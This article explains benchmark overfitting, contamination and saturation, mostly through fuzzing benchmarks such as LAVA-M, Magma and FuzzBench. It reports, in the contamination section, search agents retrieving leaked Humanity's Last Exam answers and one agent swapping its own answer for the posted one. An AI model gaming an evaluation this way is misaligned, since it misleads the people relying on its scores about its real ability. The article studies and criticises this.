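# Benchmark overfitting and saturation in software testing and machine learning

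## What a benchmark measures and how known targets distort it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare software tools or machine-learning models. Each task has a target that the system must find or answer, such as a bug, a stretch of unexplored code, or an exam question. When a benchmark is public, developers know the targets before they build or adjust their systems, which can raise scores without making the systems any better at the work the benchmark is meant to represent. Software testers and machine-learning researchers have both encountered this problem and describe it in much the same terms.

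*Adversarial Benchmarking* (2026), Marcel Böhme's keynote paper for a software-testing conference, describes how researchers normally evaluate a new approach to a problem such as finding bugs automatically. They build the approach into an existing tool, collect representative instances of the problem (here, a set of programs), choose a measure of performance, and run the old tool and the new one. If the new tool does better, they call the approach effective; if it also beats every earlier tool, they call it the state of the art. Concluding that the new tool is better at finding bugs in general assumes that the programs are roughly a random sample of the ones people want to test. In machine learning, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm rests largely on beating the best earlier score.

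### Fuzzers and trained models

A fuzzer is a program that generates many inputs for another program and watches for failures. Coverage-guided fuzzers, such as the widely used AFL, start from a few sample inputs called seeds, such as a small image file for a program that reads images. The fuzzer repeatedly picks a seed, mutates it by flipping bits, overwriting bytes or cutting pieces out, and runs the program on the result. Instructions added to the program record which branches of the code each run reaches. If an input reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed; otherwise the fuzzer discards it. If the program crashes or hangs, the fuzzer saves the input so that a programmer can look for the bug. This process needs no knowledge of the input format, but it has trouble with checks that only one exact value will pass. For example, if a program compares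 four bytes of input with a fixed number, a random guess succeeds about once in four billion tries.

Testers score fuzzers by the bugs they find or by code coverage, the share of the program's code that their inputs execute. Bugs are rare, so several fuzzers may find none in a well-made program. Coverage still distinguishes them, and a fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it never runs. But coverage is an imperfect substitute for bug finding. *Benchmarks Are Our Measure of Progress. Or Are They?* (Böhme, 2025) revisits an experiment in which Böhme, László Szekeres and Jonathan Metzman ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours at a time. Fuzzers that covered more code tended to find more bugs, but ranking fuzzers by coverage agreed only moderately with ranking them by bugs found. Other benchmarks therefore use programs with known bugs, either organic ones, which programmers made by accident,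 or injected ones, which researchers added on purpose.

Developers train a machine-learning model on examples. To make one that recognises animals, they collect correctly labelled photographs, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. A large enough model could do this by memorising the photographs, so its score on them is weak evidence that it can recognise animals in new ones. Developers therefore keep some of the data out of training and score the model on that part, called the test set or holdout. If the test items are a random sample, the score estimates how the model would do on all photographs of that sort. If the model gets a fraction *s* of *n* items right, the standard error of the estimate is about √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), or 1.3 percentage points for a score of 80 per cent on 1,000 items. The estimate and its standard error are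 valid only while the model is independent of the test data, a condition that *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) treats as central.

Developers train large language models on text from much of the internet, and whoever runs a test often does not know, and cannot control, what text a model was trained on. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* compares the result to an exam for which some students have crammed, since a worse model may score higher because it was trained on more material like the test.

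### The gap between two benchmarks

Böhme gives a testable definition of benchmark overfitting. Suppose a tool's maintainer tests every possible improvement on the same benchmark, B. If the tool's score on B rises but its score on a separate, hidden benchmark, B′, built by the same selection method, stays the same or falls, the gain is specific to B.

Take two invented bug-finding tools, each scored by the percentage of a benchmark's bugs that it finds, before and after a year of work:

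| | Score on B | Score on B′ |
|---|---|---|
| Tool X | 50 → 60 | 50 → 59 |
| Tool Y | 50 → 75 | 50 → 48 |

Y now leads X by 15 points on the public benchmark but trails it by 11 on B′. None of Y's improvement carries over to B′, while nearly all of X's does, and the one point missing from X's improvement could easily be due to chance.

The comparison is between gains because B′ may be harder than B, in which case every tool would score lower on it even if none had overfitted. B′ must also come from the same selection method. If B holds image readers and B′ holds web browsers, a tool may do badly on B′ because the programs are of a different kind. Two tools can also overfit by the same amount, which makes both scores misleading but leaves the order of the tools correct. The Max Planck Institute essay reports that in image recognition, rankings of models have carried over from one dataset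 to another far better than scores have.

### How the gap arises

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" ("target" here means a goal). The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the idea in 1975, writing about monetary policy. The wording is usually traced to *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's essay on audit in British universities. The law doesn't explain how this happens, but for benchmarks there are at least three mechanisms, none of which requires bad faith.

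Developers can create a gap just by choosing among many versions of a system based on their scores. Any score on a finite test reflects both ability and luck. Picking the top scorer out of many versions therefore also selects for luck, which does not carry over to B′. Hardt describes how this happens in machine-learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a hidden holdout set. Teams pursue changes that raise the score and try something else when it falls. From the first such change onwards, the model depends on the holdout data, even though the team has never seen it. The public score can keep rising while true performance stays the same. The same can happen when a fuzzer's maintainer keeps each change that finds more of a benchmark's bugs.

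A tool can also score misleadingly well because one of its features happens to suit a benchmark's peculiarities. In 2018 the fuzzer Angora far outscored its rivals on LAVA-M, a benchmark of injected bugs, and its developers presented its use of gradient descent to search for inputs as their key contribution. Zeller, Just and Greshake (2019), in *When Results Are All That Matters*, report that plain random search did about as well on LAVA-M. The conditions for triggering the injected bugs all depend on particular four-byte values. Angora also extracts such values and copies them into the input, which almost always satisfied the condition on the first attempt. Zeller and colleagues still thought gradient descent was promising, and they warned against singling out Angora's developers, who had published their code and answered questions.

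The Angora case fits Böhme's definition only in part. A second benchmark, B′, made by LAVA-M's method would presumably also consist of four-byte checks, and Angora would do well on it too. Zeller and colleagues expect Angora to get good results on very similar programs. B′ can therefore expose a feature that suits one particular set of programs or bugs, but not one that suits the way the makers produce their bugs. Exposing the latter requires a benchmark built by a different method.

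Known bugs can distort a comparison even when nobody tunes a fuzzer to find them. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a project whose programmers run AFL during development and fix the bugs it finds. If researchers later build a benchmark from bugs in the project's released versions, it will lack the bugs that AFL is good at finding. Another fuzzer may then look better than AFL, and a team that switches to it may be disappointed.

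The third and simplest mechanism is that the system gets access to the answers. Test questions and their solutions may be in a language model's training text, or the model may find them during the test if it can search the web. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts. For a little over 3 per cent of the questions, the agents found a copy of the exam, with answers, on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. In one logged case, the agent compared the posted answer with its own different answer and gave the posted one. When the experimenters blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percentage points. This is a drop of only about half a point over the whole exam, but the gap between top systems is sometimes not much larger.

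Later estimates are higher. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested agents on six sets of medical questions. In MedMCQA, one of the older sets, their main agent retrieved the answer outright for nearly a quarter of the questions. They estimate that scores were inflated by up to 4 per cent, with the highest figure for biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. That figure is uncertain because the subset has 149 questions and the agent found an explicit answer to only three of them. The estimate also assumes that the questions whose searches led to benchmark-related sites were no easier than the rest. In the same comparison on MedQA, another of the sets, the agent scored lower when such sites appeared in its search results (88 per cent) than when they did not (93 per cent), perhaps because harder questions lead to longer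 searches.

### Overfitting, contamination and saturation

Researchers call this third mechanism contamination: benchmark questions or answers reach a model through its training data or by look-up during the test. It is easily confused with overfitting because leaked answers can produce the gap between B and B′ that Böhme describes. Overfitting is a pattern in the scores, and contamination is one possible cause of it. The competition team that tunes its model by a holdout score overfits without seeing any answers. Contamination can also barely change a score. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, Han and colleagues found that one agent retrieved a copy with answers for about 1 per cent of the questions and scored only 1.3 points higher on those than on the others.

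Saturation is a property of a benchmark, not of any single system. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the differences between the top models are too small to tell from statistical noise and the scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. They also define a numerical index of saturation. They use the term stagnation when the top models are indistinguishable but still well below that limit, a state that better models may end. Their definition of saturation does not depend on human performance, because a benchmark can still separate models that have all passed the human level.

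Scores of 97 and 98 per cent can result from leaked answers, from overfitting by developers or from models learning the task. Akhtar and colleagues point out that the last of these is good news, because saturation of a valid benchmark means that the task can count as solved. School mathematics contests come close to a clean example of this. MathArena, an evaluation platform, tests language models on problems from recurring competitions soon after the problems are released, when the models are very unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In an analysis drawing on MathArena's results, from the period when GPT-5 was the leading model, the research group Epoch AI sorted contest problems by difficulty and found that several models scored above 95 per cent at each of the easier levels. Those problems no longer separate the best models, most likely because the models can solve them.

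### Hidden, randomised and renewed targets

Benchmark makers have tried three kinds of remedy. One is to keep the test items secret and tell developers only their scores. Developers can still learn about the hidden items from the scores, so Hardt and co-workers designed a reusable holdout, in which an algorithm answers developers' queries about the hidden data and limits how much any single item can affect each answer. The number of queries it can safely answer grows roughly with the square of the number of items.

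Benchmark designers can also randomise the targets, so that there is no short list of bugs or questions to prepare for. Görz and colleagues do this for fuzzers with mutants, which are copies of a program that each contain one small, automatically generated change, such as "less than" turned into "greater than or equal to". The changes are spread throughout the code, and the fuzzer has to produce inputs that reveal them.

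Benchmark designers can also make the targets more varied, so that a single trick raises scores less, and replace them before developers have long to adapt. Wang and colleagues recommend using a program to generate new questions, as an alternative to private test sets. MathArena takes its new questions from competitions. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lists the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and the February 2026 Harvard-MIT tournament among its recent additions.

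## LAVA-M: injected bugs that simple tricks could find

Researchers created LAVA-M, the benchmark on which Angora outscored its rivals, because in 2016 they had few programs whose bugs they already knew. They need such programs to measure how many bugs a tool misses. In *LAVA* (2016), Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues mention an earlier team that spent about six months assembling 14 well-annotated bugs. They also expected public collections to lose their value quickly, because developers would train their tools on them. They therefore wrote LAVA (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition), a system that inserts bugs into the source code of existing C programs. It needs about 15 seconds per bug for a small program, so testers can discard a set of bugs and generate a new one.

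### How LAVA injects a bug

LAVA runs the program on an ordinary input file and follows each byte of the file through the program's memory, a technique called taint tracking. It counts how many branches each byte has affected and how many computation steps separate each variable from the raw bytes. It then picks variables with low counts for both. Such a variable is often a plain copy of four input bytes that the program reads and then barely uses, such as a little-used field in a file header. Changing those bytes does not send the program down a different path, so they make a good trigger.

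LAVA also looks for a function call later in the same run where a corrupted argument would damage memory. There it adds a comparison between the four bytes and a constant. In simplified form, the edit looks like this:

```c
/* before: copy n bytes from s to d */
memcpy(d, s, n);

/* after: b holds four input bytes that the program barely uses */
memcpy(d + (b == 0x6c617661) * b, s, n);
```

In C, a comparison has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so for almost every input the added term is 0 and the program copies the data to the right place. If the four bytes spell "lava" (6c 61 76 61 in hexadecimal), the program writes about 1.8 billion bytes past the right place and almost certainly crashes. LAVA compiles the altered program, runs it on the original file with those four bytes changed, and keeps the bug only if the program crashes. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tried 2,000 random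 candidates in each of four programs, and between a tenth and just over half of them worked, depending on the program.

The first benchmark in the LAVA paper, LAVA-1, consisted of 69 copies of a program called file, each with one bug. Some of the bugs needed one exact value, while others accepted any value within a range. A well-known fuzzer, which the paper did not name, ran for five hours on each copy. It found none of the 12 bugs that needed an exact value, but about three-quarters of the 26 bugs that accepted at least two million values. For this fuzzer, the difficulty of a bug depended mostly on the odds of guessing its trigger.

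The LAVA team wanted LAVA-M to have many bugs in the same program. Bugs with different kinds of trigger interfered with one another, so the team made every bug trigger on an exact four-byte value. They injected 2,265 bugs into four small Unix utilities: base64, which decodes data stored as text; md5sum, which verifies file checksums; uniq, which drops repeated lines; and who, which lists the users logged in. The who program received 2,136 of the bugs because it reads a binary file full of unused fields.

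In five hours per program, the fuzzer found 16 of the bugs. A second tool, based on symbolic execution, found 27. Symbolic execution treats the input as unknowns, collects the conditions along a path through the program as equations, and uses a solver to find an input that satisfies them. Both tools found only two of the same bugs, so together they found 41 of 2,265. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues took the small overlap as a sign that their bugs did not favour one search method. But every bug had the same kind of trigger, so a trick that worked on one was likely to work on most of them. The researchers did recommend a variety of triggers for any full-scale evaluation, and they pointed out that some ways of writing the comparison would make the bugs much easier for a fuzzer to find.

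*The LAVA Synthetic Bug Corpora* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2016) released LAVA-M to the public that October, with a list of the bugs and an input that triggers each one.

### The arithmetic of a four-byte check

A fuzzer that guesses at random in the right place has 2³² four-byte values to choose from, so at 1,000 runs a second it needs about 50 days on average to trigger one bug. Coverage feedback does not help, because a guess with three correct bytes fails the comparison just as a guess with none does, and the fuzzer discards both.

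Comparison splitting removes this obstacle. Before fuzzing, a compiler rewrites the check as four smaller ones:

```c
if ((b >> 24) == 0x6c)
  if (((b >> 16) & 0xff) == 0x61)
    if (((b >> 8) & 0xff) == 0x76)
      if ((b & 0xff) == 0x61)
        /* all four bytes match: the bug triggers */
```

Each correct byte now opens a new branch, and the fuzzer keeps the input that reached it as a seed. A byte has 256 possible values, so finding four correct bytes takes about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, or one second. The fuzzer must also change the right part of the file, and the seed for `who` was 768 bytes long. If the fuzzer picks positions at random, the split check takes roughly 790,000 tries, or 13 minutes, while the original check would take about a century.

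A fuzzer can also skip the guessing, because the compiled program contains the constant. A short script can disassemble the program and list every constant in it. The fuzzer then uses the list as a dictionary, a set of values to paste into its inputs. With 100 constants and about 765 positions, trying every combination takes about 76,500 runs, or a little over a minute. A fuzzer that also tracks which input bytes reach the comparison, as Angora does, has both the value and its position, so it needs only one try.

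These techniques are legitimate because many real file formats begin with a fixed signature, and a fuzzer that can't produce it never gets past the first check. LAVA-M's weakness was that it tested little besides the ability to pass such checks.

### AFL with a dictionary

By early 2018, several research teams had published LAVA-M scores. Chen and Chen (2018), in *Angora*, compared their fuzzer with others, including AFL without a dictionary and Steelix, the previous leader:

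| Program | Listed bugs | AFL, 5 hours | Steelix, 5 hours | Angora, 10 minutes (who: 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniq | 28 | 9 | 7 | 29 |
| base64 | 44 | 0 | 43 | 48 |
| md5sum | 57 | 0 | 28 | 57 |
| who | 2,136 | 1 | 194 | 1,541 |

Some of Angora's scores exceed the number of listed bugs because it also triggered 103 bugs that LAVA's makers had injected but could not trigger themselves.

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, one of LAVA-M's makers, suspected that the AFL results were too weak a baseline. *Of Bugs and Baselines* (March 2018) describes a test in which he gave AFL a dictionary of strings and constants that a simple script had extracted from each program. He also tried laf-intel, a modified AFL that splits comparisons. Each set-up ran for one hour per program. Angora was the only published tool that did better than AFL with a dictionary, which found nearly every bug in uniq, base64 and md5sum.

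The who program took longer, so Dolan-Gavitt gave it 24 hours. AFL normally starts with a stage in which it tries its dictionary entries at one position after another. There were so many constants to try that AFL had finished only 12 per cent of this stage after a day. He then skipped the stage and combined the dictionary with comparison splitting, which brought the total to 1,731 of 2,136 bugs, or 81 per cent. Elsewhere in the post he gives 93.7 per cent for the combined techniques, perhaps counting every bug found by at least one of several set-ups.

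Dolan-Gavitt ran each set-up once, although a colleague had advised him to repeat the runs because fuzzers behave randomly, so small differences between his set-ups mean little. A rise from one bug to 1,731 is far too large to be luck, though some of it comes from running for a day instead of five hours. The test also doesn't show that AFL is as good as Angora, which found its 1,541 bugs in 1/32 of the time. Part of AFL's improvement on md5sum had nothing to do with constants. Dolan-Gavitt replaced a seed that made the program check 20 files with one that listed a single small file, and AFL then ran more than ten times as fast.

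Dolan-Gavitt concluded that LAVA-M's shelf life was "pretty much up" about a year and a half after its release. The benchmark was nearly saturated on three of its four programs, where AFL, a standard tool, scored close to the maximum with a word list, or dictionary. AFL's developers had not adapted it to the benchmark, since it had supported dictionaries since January 2015, before LAVA-M existed. Only the script that filled the dictionary was tailored to LAVA's triggers.

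### The wrong explanation for Angora's score

Angora treats a comparison in the program as a quantity to minimise. For a check that *a* equals *b*, it minimises *f* = |*a* − *b*|, which is 0 when the check succeeds. Angora has no formula for how *f* depends on the input, so it estimates the slope. It changes one input value *x* by a small amount δ, runs the program again, and computes (*f*(*x* + δ) − *f*(*x*))/δ. It does this for each value that affects the comparison, then moves them all in the direction that lowers *f*, and repeats. This is gradient descent, which developers also use to train neural networks.

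Chen and Chen attributed their lead on LAVA-M to gradient descent. Earlier fuzzers copied constants from the program into the input, but copying fails if the program does arithmetic on the input before the comparison, because the bytes that satisfy the check then differ from the constant. Gradient descent can still find those bytes. The argument is sound in general but applies little to LAVA-M, because LAVA chooses trigger bytes that undergo little or no arithmetic before the check.

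Kai Greshake came across the problem while trying to improve Angora for his bachelor's thesis at Saarland University. Zeller and colleagues' finding that copied constants explain the LAVA-M score comes from his experiments. Random search fell behind gradient descent only when it started from a random value instead of the copied one. This comparison is much stronger evidence than the totals that the copying produced the score.

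Chen and Chen had run their own comparison on eight real programs instead of LAVA-M. They gave inputs generated by AFL to three versions of Angora. In the file program, gradient descent satisfied 87 per cent of the conditions, copying constants plus random search 76 per cent, and random search alone 64 per cent. Across the eight programs, gradient descent's lead over copying ranged from less than one percentage point to nearly 16. Zeller and colleagues objected that AFL works by random mutation, so its inputs had already passed the checks that random search can easily pass, which put random search at a disadvantage. They also objected that the gradient-descent version copied constants too, so it could hardly do worse than the version that combined copying with random search.

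If both versions copied constants, the objection about copying can't explain the 11-point lead on the program file. The lead must then come from something else in Angora's search, but not necessarily from gradient descent, because the code contained routines that the paper doesn't describe. One inserts fixed values known to cause overflows. Another adjusts the input values one at a time, and according to Zeller and colleagues it was mainly responsible for solving conditions that depend on many values. Chen and Chen replied that Angora uses it only after descent along the full gradient has failed. This evidence doesn't show how much gradient descent adds on real programs.

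Zeller and colleagues also found unexplained settings in Angora's code. The fuzzer gave up on a condition after 376 attempts, and sometimes allowed 66 more. These values look as if someone tuned them by trial and error. Chen and Chen answered that the values seemed to work well on most programs, but that they had not rigorously evaluated them or looked for the best ones. They agreed that a fuzzer can solve a check against a constant at once by copying that constant to the right place, but maintained that gradient descent helps with other kinds of checks.

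None of this proves that Chen and Chen tuned Angora to LAVA-M, and the limit of 376 attempts is some evidence against it. Whenever gradient descent solved a condition on LAVA-M, it did so within 50 attempts, and Zeller and colleagues calculated that a limit of 50 would have improved the score. A developer tuning that setting to the benchmark would probably have lowered it. The reanalysis does establish that Chen and Chen credited their LAVA-M result to the wrong part of their tool, though this finding rests on the published code, which they had been changing for a year. They did not supply the version used for the paper when Zeller and colleagues asked for it.

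Angora also did well outside LAVA-M. In five hours on each of the eight real programs, it produced 175 distinct crashes, compared with 41 for AFL. Crash counts can overstate the number of bugs, because one bug may crash a program in several ways, but Angora also executed more code than AFL in all eight programs.

In a follow-up post, Zeller and colleagues recommended that researchers who combine several new techniques replace each in turn with a naive version and measure how much performance drops. They also recommended that someone other than the developers compare the tools on programs the developers have not seen, because developers may fit their tools to a benchmark without noticing. They suggested the Rode0day contest as a starting point.

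### Rode0day: new bugs every month

LAVA's makers planned from the start to replace their bugs regularly. The talk *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016) outlined a service where developers could request a new set of unknown bugs, submit what they found and be graded automatically. Rode0day, a monthly competition that began in May 2018, put much of this into practice. In *Rode0day*, Fasano (2019) counted 35 competing bug-finders and thousands of injected bugs in more than 50 programs over the first year.

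Tuning a fuzzer to the particular bugs in last month's programs doesn't help a team this month, but a script that extracts constants from a program works just as well on new constants.

The organisers therefore made some of the triggers harder as well. A newer version of LAVA reads three separate values *x*, *y* and *z* from the input and combines them with a constant *C* that differs from bug to bug. The bug triggers if they satisfy one of these equations:

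- *C*(*x* + *y*) = *z*
- *xy* − *z* = *C*
- (*x* + 2)(*y* + 3)(*z* + 1) = *C*

Pasting *C* into the input should no longer be enough, and splitting the comparison into bytes should not help much. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) followed one such bug, which used the second equation, in the network tool tcpdump. In their seven-day runs, AFL typically needed about three days to find it, even with a dictionary. Angora took less than two minutes, and QSYM, a fuzzer that incorporates symbolic execution, took a little over two hours.

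The fuzzers found simpler solutions than the makers had intended. If *y* is 1 and *z* is 0, the equation *xy* − *z* = *C* reduces to *x* = *C*, which is the old four-byte check. Bundt and colleagues think this is probably how AFL succeeded, since its dictionary contained *C*. The new trigger greatly slowed the copying trick but did not stop it from working.

### Injected bugs compared with organic ones

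Bundt and colleagues, some of whom had helped create LAVA, used programs from the Rode0day contest to check whether success with injected bugs predicts success with organic ones. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets, 16 from the contest and the four LAVA-M programs. Most runs lasted 24 hours and a few lasted 28 days. The study used more than 80 years of processor time.

Bundt and colleagues confirmed Dolan-Gavitt's finding about dictionaries on a larger scale and with repeated runs. In a set of 24-hour experiments, AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs without a dictionary and 655 with one. They want researchers to report whether they used a dictionary, which most fuzzing papers omit, because that choice can matter more than the choice of fuzzer.

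Rode0day's bugs were slightly harder to find than LAVA-M's. Among the easier programs in each collection, the median time to find a bug was about one minute for LAVA-M and four minutes for Rode0day. Among Rode0day's harder programs, the median was around three hours, well within the usual day-long fuzzing run.

QSYM found the most bugs in 10 of the 16 contest programs. Angora came first in two, one of them tcpdump, but failed to generate any new inputs for four others, which Bundt and colleagues attribute to its fragile taint tracking. Where it worked, Angora could also find injected bugs in sets that appeared after its LAVA-M result. This is some further evidence that its developers had not fitted it to the particular bugs in LAVA-M. It is not much evidence about organic bugs, because LAVA had injected most of the new bugs too.

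The contest programs also contained at least 50 organic bugs that others had already reported publicly. None of the eight fuzzers found any of them in any experiment.

The result of none in 50 exaggerates the difference between organic and injected bugs. Of the 35 organic bugs for which Bundt and colleagues had a triggering input, 17 were in tcpdump and needed command-line options that the experiments did not use, so no input file could have reached them. Most of the organic bugs also corrupt memory without causing a visible crash unless testers compile the program with an extra checking tool, AddressSanitizer, and the experiments ran without it. Fuzzers had been testing some of these programs for years, so the easy organic bugs were gone before the study began, whereas the injected bugs were new. In a later experiment on Google's FuzzBench platform, improved versions of two of the fuzzers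 occasionally found three of the four known bugs in the file utility.

The locations of the bugs are better evidence that the difference is real. Bundt and colleagues defined a program's main path as the connections between pieces of code that the fuzzers typically covered within an hour. In the three programs that contained known organic bugs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs were at most one step from the main path. But two organic bugs in the program `file` that needed no extra checking tool to detect were at least two functions away from it. Reaching them required going through code that the fuzzers rarely entered, even though the fuzzers had covered all but 13 of the 1,831 blocks of code that the known triggering inputs execute.

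The bugs cluster because LAVA injects them only along a path that the program has already taken with an ordinary input, which is how it can guarantee that every bug has a trigger. A fuzzer that starts from a similar input is already close to the bugs and only has to get past the comparison. Harder equations make the comparison more difficult to pass but don't move the bugs. Placing bugs anywhere in the code, as testers do with mutants, avoids the clustering but loses the guarantee, since there may be no input that reveals a given change.

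Bundt and colleagues thought that future evaluations should drop LAVA-M and the easier Rode0day programs but not abandon injected bugs altogether. Injecting bugs takes little effort, and testers can tell exactly which bug caused a crash. They proposed injecting bugs that have triggers modelled on those of organic bugs, resist dictionaries and comparison splitting, and lie further from the main path. They regarded placing bugs further from the main path as a major research problem. The obvious way to find a working trigger deep inside a program is symbolic execution, which some fuzzers also use, so the new bugs might again suit the tools under test.

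By then, most researchers had stopped using LAVA-M. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. Of the 22 papers from 2019, 10 used LAVA-M; of the 31 from 2023, only 2 did. Some of the later papers used it only to allow comparison with older results. Researchers who dropped LAVA-M did not always switch to a better benchmark, since 91 of the 150 papers used no standard benchmark.

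Schloegel and colleagues report that artificially injected bugs are "generally no longer recommended" for evaluating fuzzers, because they are often shallow and easy to reach. They advise researchers to test on real programs that earlier studies used, and on established benchmarks such as FuzzBench. They also recommend running each fuzzer at least ten times and testing each new component separately. Separate tests would have caught the mistake about gradient descent.

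## Magma, FuzzBench and contests with hidden programs

LAVA-M's bugs were all alike because one system generated them. Two benchmarks from 2020 use real software instead. Magma reinserts previously fixed bugs into current programs. FuzzBench, a free Google service, runs fuzzers on widely used open-source programs and mainly measures how much code they cover. Both benchmarks are public, so developers can still tune their fuzzers to them.

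### Putting real bugs back

Crash counts can greatly exaggerate the number of bugs. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, fuzzed a small utility called cxxfilt and grouped the crashes by the code each one had executed, as AFL does. This left 57,142 seemingly distinct crashes, but nine patches fixed them all.

Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) built *Magma* from bug reports to get a reliable bug count. For each suitable report, they found the code change that fixed the bug, identified the lines that mattered, and undid those lines in the latest version of the program. This method, which they call forward-porting, brings together bugs from many older versions, so Magma began with about 17 bugs per program, while two earlier collections of real bugs had one or two.

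Just before the faulty line they insert a canary, a piece of code that records when the fuzzer gets there and whether the condition for the bug holds. In simplified form, the canary for a possible division by zero looks like this:

```c
record(42, (a == 0) | (b == 0));   /* bug 42: is either value zero? */
x = c / (a * b);
```

Magma's canaries check whether a bug's trigger condition is met by evaluating the whole condition every time, without branching. An `if` statement could make the same check, but it would add a branch to the program, which could guide a fuzzer that looks for new branches towards the bug. A fuzzer that follows data through memory might still detect the canaries, so Hazimeh and colleagues suggest repeating the runs without them to see whether the results change.

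Canaries also distinguish reaching a bug from triggering it. In the first experiment, all seven fuzzers reached the faulty line of one OpenSSL bug in about ten seconds, but they needed up to 20 hours on average to trigger the bug.

Copying constants out of the program worked very well on LAVA-M, but it can fail on real bugs. One of Magma's bugs is in libpng, a library that reads PNG images. For a common type of colour image, libpng multiplies the width by three, adds one, and later divides by the result. It uses 32-bit arithmetic, where 2³² wraps round to zero. A width of 1,431,655,765 gives exactly 2³², so the program divides by zero. That width doesn't appear in the code, so no script could extract it. Only three of the seven fuzzers triggered the bug. The fastest was SymCC-AFL, which can solve for the width using symbolic execution.

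Hazimeh and colleagues ran each fuzzer ten times for a day and ten times for a week on each program, which took 200,000 hours of processor time. In the day-long runs the fuzzers together triggered 43 of the 118 bugs, and no single fuzzer triggered more than 37. Every fuzzer consistently found the same 17 easy bugs.

Magma was therefore far from saturated, but its makers acknowledge that a fixed benchmark is open to overfitting, so they aim to keep updating it. Forward-porting bugs is slow manual work, but it does not require an expert. Two undergraduates with no background in software security added more than 60 bugs in one semester. Still, Magma has grown only modestly since 2020. *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports 138 bugs in nine programs in the latest version, up from 118 in seven. All seven original programs are still there, so a developer who tuned a fuzzer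 to the first version would still benefit.

Magma may also favour bugs that existing fuzzers can find. Undoing a fix does not always restore a working bug, because later changes to the program may have made the bug impossible to trigger. Hazimeh and colleagues therefore looked for an input that triggers each bug, using bug reports where they could and running fuzzers otherwise. They had inputs for only 54 of the 118 bugs, and they regard only those as a sound basis for measuring a fuzzer's performance.

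They concede that this may skew Magma towards bugs that fuzzers can discover, but don't see it as a problem, because anyone who triggers another bug adds it to the verified list. This answers the objection only in part, because the people most likely to trigger further bugs are those running fuzzers on Magma. A bug that no current fuzzer can trigger will probably remain unverified. The bias is the opposite of the one in Görz and colleagues' example, where a project's programmers had already fixed the bugs that AFL finds easily. Magma puts fixed bugs back, including those that fuzzers found.

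### One suite consulted after every change

FuzzBench takes its programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes hundreds of open-source projects. *FuzzBench* (Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues, 2021) describes a standard experiment in which each fuzzer runs 20 times on each of about 20 programs. Each run lasts 23 hours because the cheap cloud machines Google uses shut down after 24. With ten fuzzers, the experiment takes about 11 years of processor time, which Google provides for free.

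FuzzBench can also count bugs, but Metzman and colleagues chose coverage as the main measure because bugs are sparse. Even Magma had only 7 to 22 bugs per program, compared with thousands of places in the code where a bug could be. To keep the comparison fair, FuzzBench measures coverage with a separate tool that none of the fuzzers uses. But when Holl, Weiß and Borgolte examined how FuzzBench analyses coverage, they found problems at every stage that could affect the reported figures.

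The developers of libFuzzer, honggfuzz and AFL++ (a successor to AFL) use FuzzBench continuously. When considering a change, they run the old and new versions side by side to see which covers more code. LibFuzzer's developers noticed that it did badly on the database program SQLite, traced this to inputs that were much too large, and found a mistake in the code that mixes two inputs. AFL++'s developers found that code they had borrowed from another fuzzer made ordinary runs less effective. Honggfuzz's developer tried features from libFuzzer, saw that they helped, and adopted them.

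Such improvements should also help on other programs, since a bug in the code that mixes inputs makes a fuzzer worse on any program. But testing every change on the same benchmark is the situation described in Böhme's definition of overfitting, so some of the gains may be specific to the benchmark's programs.

Metzman and colleagues chose the default set of 22 programs to keep researchers from optimising their tools in ways that would not apply elsewhere. The programs read many kinds of input, including fonts, network traffic, images and database queries. Metzman and colleagues believe that a fuzzer tuned to such a large and varied set will probably do well in general. This is plausible, and LAVA-M's dictionary trick has little effect here, since the ranking barely changed when they removed all dictionaries. But they did not test their belief on programs outside the set. They repeated the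 main experiment twice and got similar rankings, which shows that 20 runs are enough to average out most of the luck, but both repeats used the same programs as the original.

Developers can also tune a fuzzer to the length of a benchmark's runs. AFL normally begins with a systematic stage of small, fixed changes to each input, which Dolan-Gavitt had skipped on LAVA-M's who program. This stage can last for days and is meant to help later in the run. In 23-hour runs, AFL did significantly better without it, so AFL++'s developers turned it off by default. That probably helps most users too, because OSS-Fuzz nearly always skipped the stage. But if the stage does help after several days, a 23-hour benchmark cannot detect it.

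The same setting had probably affected earlier research. MOpt-AFL, a variant of AFL, beat AFL when AFL ran the systematic stage, but not when AFL skipped it. MOpt-AFL has a mode that sometimes avoids the stage, so some of its apparent advantage may have come from skipping it rather than from its new way of choosing mutations.

The fuzzing developer gamozolabs (2020), in *some fuzzing thoughts*, a discussion on FuzzBench's public issue tracker, suspected that developers were tuning many fuzzers to the usual benchmark lengths of 12, 24 or 72 hours. The post compares two versions of a fuzzer that differ only in how heavily they alter each input. The version with heavier changes reached the same coverage about ten times sooner at first, but the other later overtook it. A benchmark that stopped before then would favour the version that does worse over a week-long run. The example shows how such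 tuning could mislead, but it is not evidence that any particular developer had done it.

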